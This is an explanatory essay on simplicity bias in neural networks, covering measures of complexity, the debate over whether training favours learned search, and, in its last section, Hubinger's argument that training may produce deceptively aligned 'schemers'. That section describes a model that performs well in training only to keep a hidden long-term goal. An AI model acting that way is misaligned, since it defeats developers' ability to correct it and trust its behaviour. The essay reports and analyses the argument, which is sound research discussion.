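# Simplicity bias in neural networks and the prediction of what they learn inside

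## What simplicity bias is, and what would count as predicting inner structure

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions even when they are large enough to represent more complex ones. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input (such as the pixels of a photograph) into an output (such as the label "cat"). The weights start as random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them on examples until the outputs are right. Researchers have used simplicity bias to explain why trained networks also work on examples outside the training set. Some writers on AI risk go further. They argue that if training favours compact solutions, it may favour compact general algorithms, such as a search for actions that reach a goal, and that one might then be able to predict before training what a network will contain. How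 far the evidence supports that inference depends on what "simple" means and how detailed the prediction must be.

### Training, and the puzzle of generalisation

Training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. For each weight one can calculate the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates the slopes on a small random batch of examples and moves every weight a short way downhill:

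new weight = old weight − step size × slope

It then repeats this with other batches, many thousands of times. A network generalises if it also does well on inputs that weren't used in training.

It is surprising that large neural networks generalise, because they are flexible enough to memorise random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on new ones. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same architecture again with the same settings. The network again reached 100% on the training images, which it could only do by memorising them, and scored 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing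 gives. Classical learning theory explains good generalisation by a limit on how flexible the functions a method can return are. A network that can fit random labels has no useful limit of that kind, yet it generalises well when trained on real ones. The usual explicit restraints don't explain this either. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the real-label score on new images only from 85.75% to 86.03%.

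Since the network can memorise, many settings of its weights fit the real training images perfectly but give nonsense on other images. SGD finds a setting that fits the training images and also gives sensible results elsewhere. The data can't explain why SGD reaches this setting rather than the others, because they all fit equally well. The explanation must lie in inductive biases, which Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define as "the factors other than the data that influence the solutions they discover". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish this from regularisation in the older sense, where a method accepts a worse fit to the data in exchange for a simpler model. Here all the candidates fit perfectly, so choosing among them doesn't worsen the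 fit.

Simplicity bias is the proposal that when several functions fit the training data equally well, a neural network tends to learn the simpler one. The proposal has almost no content unless the measure of simplicity is specified in advance. Any method of prediction favours some functions over others, and one can always devise a description language in which the favoured functions have short descriptions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the point that every predictor can therefore count as having some simplicity bias.

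### From weights to functions

SGD changes a network's weights, but generalisation depends on the function those weights compute. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights the input-output function the network computes. The map is heavily many-to-one. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function.

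Before any training, a network with randomly drawn weights already computes some function. The probability of each function under this random draw is the network's prior over functions. The more weight settings compute a function, the higher its prior probability. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this makes simplicity bias a well-defined property of the learning set-up, whereas "generalising well" also depends on the data the network will meet later. Researchers have to measure how skewed the prior of a real architecture is.

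Path dependence is the degree to which the outcome of training depends on the course training takes. A prior can predict the outcome only if it doesn't depend much on that course. The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two extremes. With maximal path dependence, the network keeps whatever internal mechanisms it forms early, and these vary from run to run. We couldn't tell which finished network is likelier by inspecting the candidates, and would have to reason through the order in which features appear. With minimal path dependence, later mechanisms replace earlier ones and runs converge on the same result, so a fixed rule such as "the smaller circuit wins" could in principle be right. The essay leaves open which extreme real training is closer to.

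The answer may also depend on which property is measured. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that improved steadily with networks that "grokked", meaning that they fitted the training data early but began to generalise only after a long plateau. Both kinds of network learned the same features. But the networks from one regime of steady training could be compressed five times as far as the grokked ones, and compressibility is one thing "simple" might mean.

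### Six things "simple" can mean

Common measures of simplicity, such as program length and running time, can rank the same programs differently. One example is the task of deciding whether a whole number below one million is prime. A very short program can do this by trial division. It divides the number by every whole number from 2 up to the number minus one, and answers "prime" if every division leaves a remainder. For 999,983, the largest prime in the range, that takes 999,981 divisions. Stopping at the square root cuts this to 998 divisions but makes the program slightly longer. A table with one stored bit for each number needs only a single look-up, but the table is a million bits long.

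Kolmogorov complexity looks only at length. It is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that produces a given object, however long that program runs. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives an extreme case: a tower of powers 2^2^2^…, k storeys high, needs only about log k bits of program plus a constant, and the number it produces soon becomes too long to write down anywhere. The choice of language matters up to a constant. If C(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, then

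|C_Lisp(x) − C_Python(x)| ≤ b for every x,

where b does not depend on x, because a program in one language can carry an interpreter for the other. For large objects b is negligible. For small ones it can decide everything, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any given string there is some machine on which that string has minimal complexity. Kolmogorov himself, in a passage that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes, expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits and not by tens of thousands. Sterkenburg and colleagues draw the consequence for learning: the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias.

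Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general. If a program could compute it, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. Experimenters therefore use stand-ins, most often the compressibility of the output table. They write out the function's answers for all inputs in a fixed order and run an ordinary compression method, such as Lempel-Ziv, on the resulting string. Such a method looks for repeated patterns. It could shorten the table of primes because primes are rare and, after 2, always odd, but it would not find the division rule that generates the table. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared Lempel-Ziv complexity with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function and with the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input.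 The measures correlated but differed in which regularities they picked up, and the paper leaves open which of them best fits the regularities of the real world.

Circuit size counts the elementary operations (AND, OR, NOT) in a fixed wiring diagram that computes the function. A circuit has no loops, so each repetition of a step needs new parts. As a circuit, the naive prime test needs separate parts for nearly a million divisions and becomes larger than the table, which reverses the ranking by program length. According to Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, choosing the smallest circuit in general does worse than choosing the shortest program roughly when the program's running time is much larger than its description. Circuit size also differs from running time, because a wide circuit can do many operations at once. An ordinary network applies a fixed number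 of layers to each input, so a short program with a long loop is not obviously "simple" for it.

Weight norm measures how large the weights are, usually as the sum of their squares. It is the measure closest to training practice, because weight decay penalises it directly. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes this penalty as in effect a bell-shaped prior over the weights. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models, SGD finds a low-norm solution even without the penalty. Small weights need not mean a small algorithm, but the two are linked. Jacot proves that in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to what the previous layer passed on, a certain weighted sum of the absolute weights loosely tracks circuit size. Minimising the sum guarantees only that the circuit's size is at most the square of the smallest possible size, ignoring constants. If 1,000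 operations would be enough, the guarantee allows about a million. The proof also does not show that gradient descent reaches the minimum.

Finally, smoothness means that small changes in the input make small changes in the output. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a related notion based on the frequencies in a network's function. The prime test is far from smooth, because its answer changes at nearly every prime and then changes back. Jacot calls smoothness and ease of computation essentially "orthogonal" for inputs with many dimensions. For example, a step from 0 to 1 is trivial to compute but not smooth, while a smooth function of many variables may need an enormous circuit.

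So evidence about smoothness or weight norm does not by itself support a claim about short programs. Whether any of these properties makes a function more likely to be right is a separate question. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems concern the flexibility of whole classes of functions, and say they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. In their view, a preference for simple functions is a substantive assumption about the problems we give our networks.

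### Why random draws favour short programs

The usual reason for expecting a bias towards simplicity is that more programs of a given length compute a simple function than a complex one. Suppose a machine reads a program bit by bit and stops when the program is complete, so any leftover bits have no effect. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible strings of exactly 10 bits. If a function's shortest program has 3 bits, the other 7 are free, so at least 2^7 = 128 of the strings compute that function. If another function's shortest program has 8 bits, only 2 are free, so at least 2^2 = 4 strings compute it. A random draw then favours the first function by about 32 to 1, though the exact ratio depends on whether either function has other, longer programs. Each extra bit in a function's shortest program halves its share of the strings. The same idea, applied to programs of every length, underlies Solomonoff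 induction, an idealised method of prediction.

If both functions fit the training data, discarding the strings that do not fit leaves the ratio at 32 to 1. A prior can therefore break ties between functions without reducing accuracy.

The arithmetic compares individual functions, so it doesn't show whether simple functions as a group are more likely than complex ones. Suppose there is one 3-bit function and there are a hundred 8-bit ones. The 3-bit function gets 128 of the strings and the hundred together get at least 400, so the draw is more likely to give some complex function than the simple one. Complex functions usually far outnumber simple ones, and only measurement or further argument can settle which group is more likely overall. The count also doesn't depend on speed, so a 3-bit program gets its 128 strings however slowly it runs.

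For a network, the counterpart of the free bits is the freedom of the weights to vary without changing the function. But weights are not programs, and counting free bits does not guarantee that the functions with short programs are the ones that many weight settings compute. The theory that Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on predicts what form a map's bias will take if it has one, but does not prove that the map is biased.

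### Function and mechanism

Trial division and a table of primes give the same answer about whether any number below a million is prime. They compute the same function on that range by different mechanisms, where a mechanism is an algorithm together with the internal representations it works on. Their answers in that range can't reveal which one is being used. The difference matters outside the range, because trial division still works on 1,000,003 but the table has no entry for it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) places the study of mechanisms in networks at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level of analysis.

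Networks can behave identically but differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a small network with feedback loops and a chain without them that have identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart, but recording from one interior unit can do so at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) finds that even deep linear networks with the same input-output mapping can differ in their internal representations, and therefore in their sensitivity to noise.

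In a third case, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One encodes the skull's left-right symmetry, so changing a weight alters both halves together. The other, trained by SGD, usually ends up with two uncorrelated pathways, one for each side. Here SGD found the less economical mechanism for a simple function, though this is a toy example and a single picture proves little about large systems.

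A function's prior probability is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it, whatever mechanism they use. Kolmogorov complexity likewise assigns a function one number, regardless of how a particular network computes it. Evidence that training favours simple functions therefore doesn't show which mechanism computes them, unless a further premise connects a function's simplicity to its mechanism. Circuit size and running time, measured on the trained network itself, do distinguish mechanisms, but using them to predict the mechanism requires evidence about those quantities.

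### Four levels of prediction

Predictions about a network vary in detail, and evidence for a coarse prediction may not support a finer one. We can distinguish four levels of detail. At each level, the prediction has to come before training, or at least before anyone looks inside the network.

The first level is average error. Jacot cites measurements in which the test error of large language models falls in proportion to N^−0.095, where N is the amount of training data, so ten times the data cuts the error by about a fifth. Such a law can be accurate and useful, but it can't be used to identify any particular sentence that the model will get wrong.

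The second level is a network's answers on new inputs. Average error does not determine these answers. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues make a prediction at this level. They treat learning as compression, which minimises the length of the rule plus the length of the data once the rule is known. If, for illustration, a complex rule takes 100 bits more to describe than a crude shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per example, it gives the shorter total description beyond 1,000 examples. The theory therefore predicts how much training data a network needs before it abandons the shortcut, and on a partly artificial benchmark the networks followed the predicted sequence.

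The third level is the algorithm. For example, one might predict that a network trained on chess will compare possible lines of play before it picks a move, rather than just match the position to stored patterns. Two networks could differ in this way and still choose the same move in every position anyone tests.

The fourth level covers named inner parts, such as a particular circuit or a represented goal. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that suffices to produce some behaviour. A well-known example in language models is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which similar circuits, including induction heads, recur across models of different sizes. This recurrence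 suggests that prediction at this level may be possible, but researchers found it by examining the insides of trained models. Deriving the induction head from the data and the architecture beforehand would have been a much stronger achievement.

Predictions at the third or fourth level are hard even to check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, at a scale small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, several algorithms passed the standard causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. Anyone who predicts an algorithm or a circuit therefore has to say in advance which test would count as finding it, and why a rival that passes the same test would not do equally well.

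## The argument that simplicity favours learned search

The best-known attempt to predict an algorithm from simplicity bias concerns learned search, a mechanism inside a trained network that compares candidate actions or plans against an objective and picks a good one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary training might produce such a mechanism even if nobody designed it in. They call a network that works this way a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below"), because it is an optimiser produced by another optimiser, the training procedure. Their claim is about a network's mechanism and not just its behaviour, because they define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water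 in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search was done by the person who designed it.

### The compression argument

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as a move to each chess position. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good performance on some tasks requires a complex policy.
2. Among policies that perform equally well, training tends to produce the less complex ones.
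3. For many such tasks, instructions for finding a good policy by search are much shorter than the policy itself.
4. Therefore, other things being equal, training on such tasks tends to produce learned search.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. Suppose a network receives the map of one long maze and must give a route to the exit. If the route passes 10,000 junctions, each with two ways on, and the turns follow no pattern, writing it out takes about 10,000 bits. A program that explores outwards from the start, one step at a time, until it reaches the exit might need 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, however long the maze is. They suggest that with enough pressure towards short descriptions, training on a single maze might produce a network that can solve all mazes. Their larger examples are chess, Go and shogi, which have an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, a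 search through possible continuations guided by rules of thumb, does well in all of them. A classifier trained on random noise would probably gain nothing, because noise can't be compressed.

A policy generated by a short search program has low Kolmogorov complexity, and is complex only in the sense that a list of its actions would be long. A preference for short descriptions also favours the shortest adequate method, which may not be search. The maze example shows that search is more compact than a written-out route, but not that it is more compact than every other general rule. In a maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, a walker can get from the entrance to the exit by keeping one hand on the wall, which is a very short rule and involves no comparison of routes.

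Hubinger and colleagues give another argument, which rests on the diversity of the environment. They measure selection in bits, so that picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Suppose training can do P bits of selection in total and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can spend everything on tuning, which gives P/N bits per situation. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search that does x bits of selection afresh in each situation. The total per situation is then

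(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and a search does 10 bits of work but takes 200 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, pure tuning gives 100 bits per situation and search gives 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 kinds, pure tuning gives 10 bits and search gives 8 + 10 = 18. Search does better once the environment is diverse enough. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and the assumption that each kind of situation needs a completely different policy matters a great deal. If rules of thumb carry over from one situation to another, training effort doesn't have to be divided by N, and the advantage of search shrinks. The model is also an argument from performance, and would hold for a training method with no simplicity bias, so evidence for it is not evidence that simplicity produces search.

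John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion from compression. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, quotes him as saying that we can "probably rule out" a network whose behaviour comes from "a spread of situationally-activated computations", meaning a large collection of rules of thumb that each apply in particular circumstances. Wentworth argues that such a collection encodes behaviour much less compactly than a search process with one or a few simple objectives. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022), he says that a policy that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills a larger volume of weight space and training is more likely to find it.

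This argument also counts free bits, and it has the same gap. To rule out collections of rules of thumb, Wentworth's argument requires search to take up more of the weight space than all the adequate collections combined, and there may be a great many such collections. The 2019 paper's claim does not require anything so strong, because it is qualified by "other things being equal".

### Does training favour short descriptions?

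Hubinger cited double descent to support the premise that training favours low complexity. As a network gets larger, its error on new examples first falls, then rises to a peak around the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit all the training data. Beyond that size, the error falls again. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes this pattern, which also appears as training goes on for longer.

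Past the threshold every network fits the training data perfectly, so a larger one can't be doing better because it fits more closely. Following Belkin and colleagues, Hubinger argues in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) that a network at the threshold can fit the data in very few ways, which leaves little room for the inductive bias of SGD to affect the result. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, so the bias can affect which one SGD finds. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), he then reasons that if this bias is roughly a bias towards simplicity, larger networks with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones with zero training error. He made this argument to answer the worry that simplicity will matter less as AI systems grow, because in Bayesian statistics a growing amount of data swamps the prior.

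When Hubinger calls the larger network simpler, he means that it has less "essential complexity", not that it has a shorter list of weights. He grants that the weights contain a lot of noise, which essential complexity would leave out, but he has no way to measure it. The inference from better generalisation to greater simplicity also assumes Occam's razor. As Hubinger notes in a footnote, if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalises better, the razor implies that it is the simpler one. Double descent is therefore good evidence that some helpful bias exists, but very weak evidence that it is a bias towards short programs. Hubinger calls the nature of the bias the most important question that the double descent work leaves unanswered.

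Double descent may also be less general than the argument needs. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* objected that the effect disappears with early stopping, where developers end training once the error on a separate set of examples stops improving. He thought that size and better inductive bias both improve performance smoothly, with no switch from one to the other. The statisticians Polson and Sokolov, whose work Chicago Booth describes, offer a Bayesian account in which the prior, meaning the starting assumptions about the parameters, determines whether double descent appears. They use the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits both "add 4 each time", with two parameters, and a cubic equation with four. Bayesian reasoning favours the first because the cubic model spreads its probability over a far larger range of possibilities. This is a preference for simplicity, but what it favours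 depends on the modeller's choice of parameters and prior.

Another comment on the same post objected that if SGD favours smooth functions and not short descriptions, we can't conclude anything about whether it favours search. Showing that smooth functions tend to be compressible would not be enough either. Search programs are also compressible, but the two groups need not overlap, just as cats and dogs are both mammals but no cat is a dog.

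Vendrov similarly thinks that gradient descent generalises because it finds functions of low norm, and he doubts that this amounts to finding short descriptions. He argued in 2022 that if compact policies left most weights free, engineers should have been able to shrink a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10 to 100. They managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied under Wentworth's post that a region would already be very large if half the directions in weight space were free. He added that a free direction may involve many weights at once, in which case engineers can't exploit it by deleting individual weights. He also reported calculations in which the size of a region depends on how many independent features the network computes. He thought this looked like a complexity measure but wasn't sure it was Kolmogorov complexity.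 Neither side had settled the mathematical question behind this disagreement.

### Search on a fixed budget

Vendrov's main objection is that search might take too much computation even if training did favour short descriptions. Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is probably about as short as a sorting program can be, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

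Human programmers often want the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov's example is 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory, which allows 5 billion operations per answer. A game with 30 legal moves at each turn has 810,000 possible sequences of four moves. A network that evaluated every sequence could use about 6,000 operations on each, whereas a network that judged the position directly could use all 5 billion on that judgement. Search has to produce a better move than the best rules of thumb that would fit within the same limits. Vendrov expects that it usually won't, and that gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to produce search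 anyway.

Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favour learned search. They expected a penalty on running time to work against it, because training would then do more of the computation in advance and store the results as rules of thumb. They also conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. If that is true, the argument depends on which measure of simplicity describes real training. It may hold for program length, but it would fail for circuit size.

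Vendrov allows several exceptions. In domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, search has no good shortcuts to compete with, so even a weak preference for compactness might be enough to favour it. Future training methods might also force what a network learns through a narrow channel, as evolution has to pass the design of a brain through a genome. Hubinger and colleagues note that current deep learning has no such channel, since it sets each weight directly. The objection also covers only search. Gradient descent might still produce a system that represents an outcome and steers towards it without considering alternatives, as a thermostat does by comparing the actual temperature with the target.

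Wentworth replied within days that his critics had the wrong kind of search in mind. Somebody planning a trip to the grocery store notices that her calendar is the tightest constraint, finds a free hour, and picks a shop near wherever she will be, rather than listing and scoring every possible trip. Efficient search works on constraints and subproblems, and general methods can produce the rules of thumb it needs. One method is to relax the problem by ignoring some of its constraints. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, and its length helps us choose which corridor to try first. These rules of thumb depend on the environment but often not on the goal, so one set can serve many goals. Search is also recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, we can first plan a drive to Sacramento using the same method. A single routine that accepts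 any destination is more compact than a separate routine for each.

Vendrov accepted much of this. He called general methods for generating rules of thumb a strong argument for expecting something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first. He thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their output back into the same weights, and not to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. He still held that the compression argument was wrong, but he was persuaded that search might be efficient and general enough to justify its share of the budget. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, added that the world often presents situations nobody could have memorised an answer to, which directly pressures a system to solve problems in general. Wentworth agreed that he had left this out. Like the toy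 model of diversity, both considerations support learned search because it improves performance, so a reader could accept them while giving simplicity bias no role.

### Loops that have to be written out

Another objection, raised in a comment on *Inductive biases stick around*, is that description length is the right measure, but search is not short when a basic feedforward network implements it. Search programs are short because they loop, using the same few lines to generate and test each candidate. A basic feedforward network has no loops and uses each weight once per input, so each round of the search needs its own copy of the weights in a later layer. If one round takes 1,000 weights and the search runs for 20 rounds, a program with a loop has to specify 1,000 numbers, while the network needs 20,000. A set of rules of thumb that takes 10,000 weights would then be longer than the program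 but shorter than the network's search.

Training would also have to learn each copy separately. SGD calculates how the loss responds to each weight, and it has no mechanism for copying an improvement from layer 5 to the corresponding machinery in layer 9. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, applies this point to the function that scores candidates, which a transformer would have to learn again for each successive use. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related difficulty called reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, but a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it lowers the loss at all.

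Transformers are a partial exception. They apply the same weights at every position in a text, so a transformer could in principle score several candidates side by side with one scoring function. But it can't feed a layer's output back into the same layer within a single pass, which makes a wide, shallow comparison of candidates more plausible than a long chain of refinements. The objection doesn't apply to recurrent networks, which Hubinger and colleagues had already listed among the architectures more likely to produce learned search.

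### Reasoning in writing

All these objections to search in transformers date from a time when writers on the subject mostly pictured a network answering in one pass. Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next pass, and every pass uses the same weights. At 50 sequential steps per word, a chain of 10,000 words allows 500,000 sequential steps. The weights also need to contain only one round of the search procedure (propose something, check it, go back if it fails), because the model can repeat that round throughout the chain. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated the general point in 2019, arguing that the ability to save and recall intermediate results favours learned search because it relaxes the limit on running time.

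For models of this kind, the fixed budget and the unrolled loop are much weaker objections than they were in 2022, though they still apply to each single pass. Search becomes easier to implement only when its intermediate results go through the written text, because only words pass from the top of the network back to the bottom. This is not quite the hidden process that the 2019 paper described, although the routine that drives the search would still be in the weights.

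There is some evidence that a short search program is not easy to learn in this form. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines whether, when a short program solves every instance of a task, a model trained on the program's steps written out in words learns to carry it out. It finds that memorisation and verification carry over to the trained model, but search does not. One system it discusses scored 0.92 by memorising a catalogue of candidates for each type of problem. The finding counts against assuming that training will find a short search program because one exists, even when the loop is available and the steps are spelled out. But it concerns models that learn from written solutions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own chains and is rewarded when the answer is right, might give a different result.

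### What counts as search

Part of the dispute between Vendrov and Wentworth is over the meaning of "search". Vendrov means a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, and the more candidates it evaluates, the more search-like he considers it. Wentworth means any process that accepts a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. A human expert who weighs a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on analogy is "not very search-like" by Vendrov's standard, but is Wentworth's central example of search.

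The definitions also classify ordinary algebra differently. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves a system of linear equations by a fixed sequence of steps and never considers a wrong answer. Vendrov thinks it is strange to call this search, and objects that Wentworth's definition would include it. Wentworth answered a similar complaint by saying that his definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, which leaves open how many problems a method must apply to. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, proposed an intermediate definition, under which a process counts as search if it weighs proposals in some way, even if it accepts the first one it generates.

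Under these definitions, Vendrov and Wentworth disagree less than their titles suggest. Vendrov could be right that networks rarely score long lists of candidates while Wentworth is right that they acquire general methods of solving problems. But Wentworth's wider definition makes the prediction less detailed. Saying that a network can solve a broad range of problems mostly describes its behaviour, and the 2019 definition was supposed to concern what happens inside. Wentworth's definition still has one structural requirement, that the goal should be a separate input to the process, so that changing the goal redirects the rest. It leaves open which goal a learned search would have. *Searching for Search* reports that its writers were still confused about the term after a long effort to define it. An image classifier, for example, narrows a huge range of possible inputs down to one label, but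 few people would call that search.

### Predictions an experiment could check

Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical considerations instead of examples, because they expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. *My naive take on risks from learned optimization* asks what experiment could test the low-complexity premise. Using Hubinger and colleagues' own maze example, one could train a separate network on each of several single mazes, some short and some very long, and then give each network a maze it has never seen. Networks trained on the longest mazes should solve the new one if pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, and otherwise should repeat the turns they memorised. Training on thousands of random mazes would be less informative, because the diversity argument and Vendrov's exception also predict search there.

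A network that succeeds on new mazes might just be following the wall, so an experimenter has to look inside it to find out whether it searches. She could look for Wentworth's separate goal, a part of the network that represents the exit and that a collection of memorised turns would not have. If she found it, she could change it to indicate a different place and see whether the network then produces a sensible route there.

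*Searching for Search* warns that tests of this kind can mislead in both directions. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads some quantity off a network's internal activity. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network may really be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is correlated with it. A probe that finds no candidate moves shows only that the network doesn't represent them in a form the probe can read. A good search may also work on threats or other constraints instead of complete moves.

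Comparing two architectures would avoid some of these difficulties, because the prediction is about the difference between them and a fault in the test would often affect both. One network could apply a single layer 20 times and the other could have 20 separate layers, with the same task and the same number of steps. If the extra complexity of writing out loops matters, search should appear more often in the network that reuses its layer. If search appeared equally often in both, the objection from unrolled loops would be much weaker.

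## The argument that simplicity favours hidden goals

A network that searches for good actions needs an objective, but the compression argument doesn't establish which one training will give it. It may differ from the one the developers train for. Suppose a model has some long-term goal, understands that it is in training, and works out that it will keep that goal only if it performs well. It will then perform well whatever the goal is. Hubinger calls such a model deceptively aligned, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it a schemer. In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), Hubinger argued that training will produce schemers by default, partly because they are simpler than the alternatives. This is a prediction at the most detailed level, because it concerns a goal represented inside the network.

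### Identical behaviour in training

A schemer and a model that sincerely pursues the training objective give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss. We can't tell which one we have by watching it in training, and only inductive bias can explain why SGD would reach one and not the other. Hubinger compares this to training a classifier to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. If we then swap the colours, a network that learned colour and a network that learned shape will give opposite answers, although both were perfect in training. He says networks consistently learn colour.

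Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who commented on the talk, thought that cases like this depend more on the data. Image classifiers often train on small random crops of photographs, which preserve an object's texture but cut off its outline. With larger crops, he said, networks reliably learn shape. Hubinger replied that data and inductive bias are both essential. Developers can always separate colour from shape by adding a few red examples of the "blue" shape, but adding examples can't separate a schemer from a sincere model if the schemer recognises every test and gives the answer developers want.

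The argument therefore needs an account of the inductive biases of training. Hubinger says that nobody has a good one and calls the biases "really confusing". He offers two stories he finds plausible, one with high path dependence and one with low, and asks what each implies.

### The two scenarios

Both stories assume that training environments will eventually be so varied that a model can't do well without fully understanding what its developers want. In one experiment, an agent trained on a video game in which a gold coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Developers can correct this by moving the coin. Hubinger argues that after enough such corrections, every model that still does well must know that its developers want it to get the coin.

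Such a model could use this knowledge in several ways, which he illustrates with people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values. He represents an internally aligned model, which has the training objective written into it. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the book says. He represents a corrigibly aligned model, which contains a pointer that picks out the objective within the model's knowledge of the world without spelling it out again. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer, follows it to stay out of hell, though he would rather be doing mathematics.

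If training is highly path dependent, the result depends on the order in which the model's parts develop. Early in training, a model acquires knowledge of the world and proxies, rough stand-ins for the objective such as "go right". To become internally aligned, it would need near-perfect proxies before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because each correction to a proxy improves performance less than the last, and because most of the early gains on hard tasks come from understanding the world. The model will therefore come to understand the objective better than its proxies express it, and training can then improve performance by making the model act on that understanding.

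One way to connect them is to install a pointer. A simple pointer will often be slightly wrong, just as a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother may end up following a human. Training would have to correct the pointer repeatedly. The other way is to turn the existing proxies into long-term goals. The model's planning then leads it to do what the developers want for as long as they can change it. Hubinger thinks this path is shorter. He also thinks it is stable, because once a model is scheming, different long-term goals produce the same performance, so gradient descent does not push the model from one to another.

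In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk doubted that the path is short, because a model can have long-term goals only if it already has a concept of the long term and can plan that far ahead. He also doubted that a model's understanding would improve faster than its proxies. If the model uses the same internal concepts for both, he argued, its proxies should improve as its understanding does. Whoever is right, the story doesn't rely on simplicity bias, which Hubinger explicitly sets aside here. He compares only the length of each path and the gains along it.

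If path dependence is low, training runs converge on whichever solution the inductive bias favours, and simplicity becomes central. Hubinger leans slightly towards this scenario, partly because of experiments that compare gradient descent with random sampling of weights. He accepts that real training may lie between low and high path dependence.

### Splitting a model into three parts

To compare the models under low path dependence, Hubinger imagines that each consists of a world model (its knowledge of how things work), an optimisation procedure (its method of finding good actions) and an objective. Then

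complexity of the model = complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimisation procedure + complexity of the objective,

where complexity is roughly the length of the code needed to write the part down. All the models understand the world equally well and plan equally well, so he treats the first two terms as the same for each. Only the objective differs. An internally aligned model has to spell out the whole training objective. A corrigibly aligned one needs a pointer accurate enough to pick out that objective in every situation. A schemer needs only the simplest goal that extends over the long term, such as having as many gold coins as possible.

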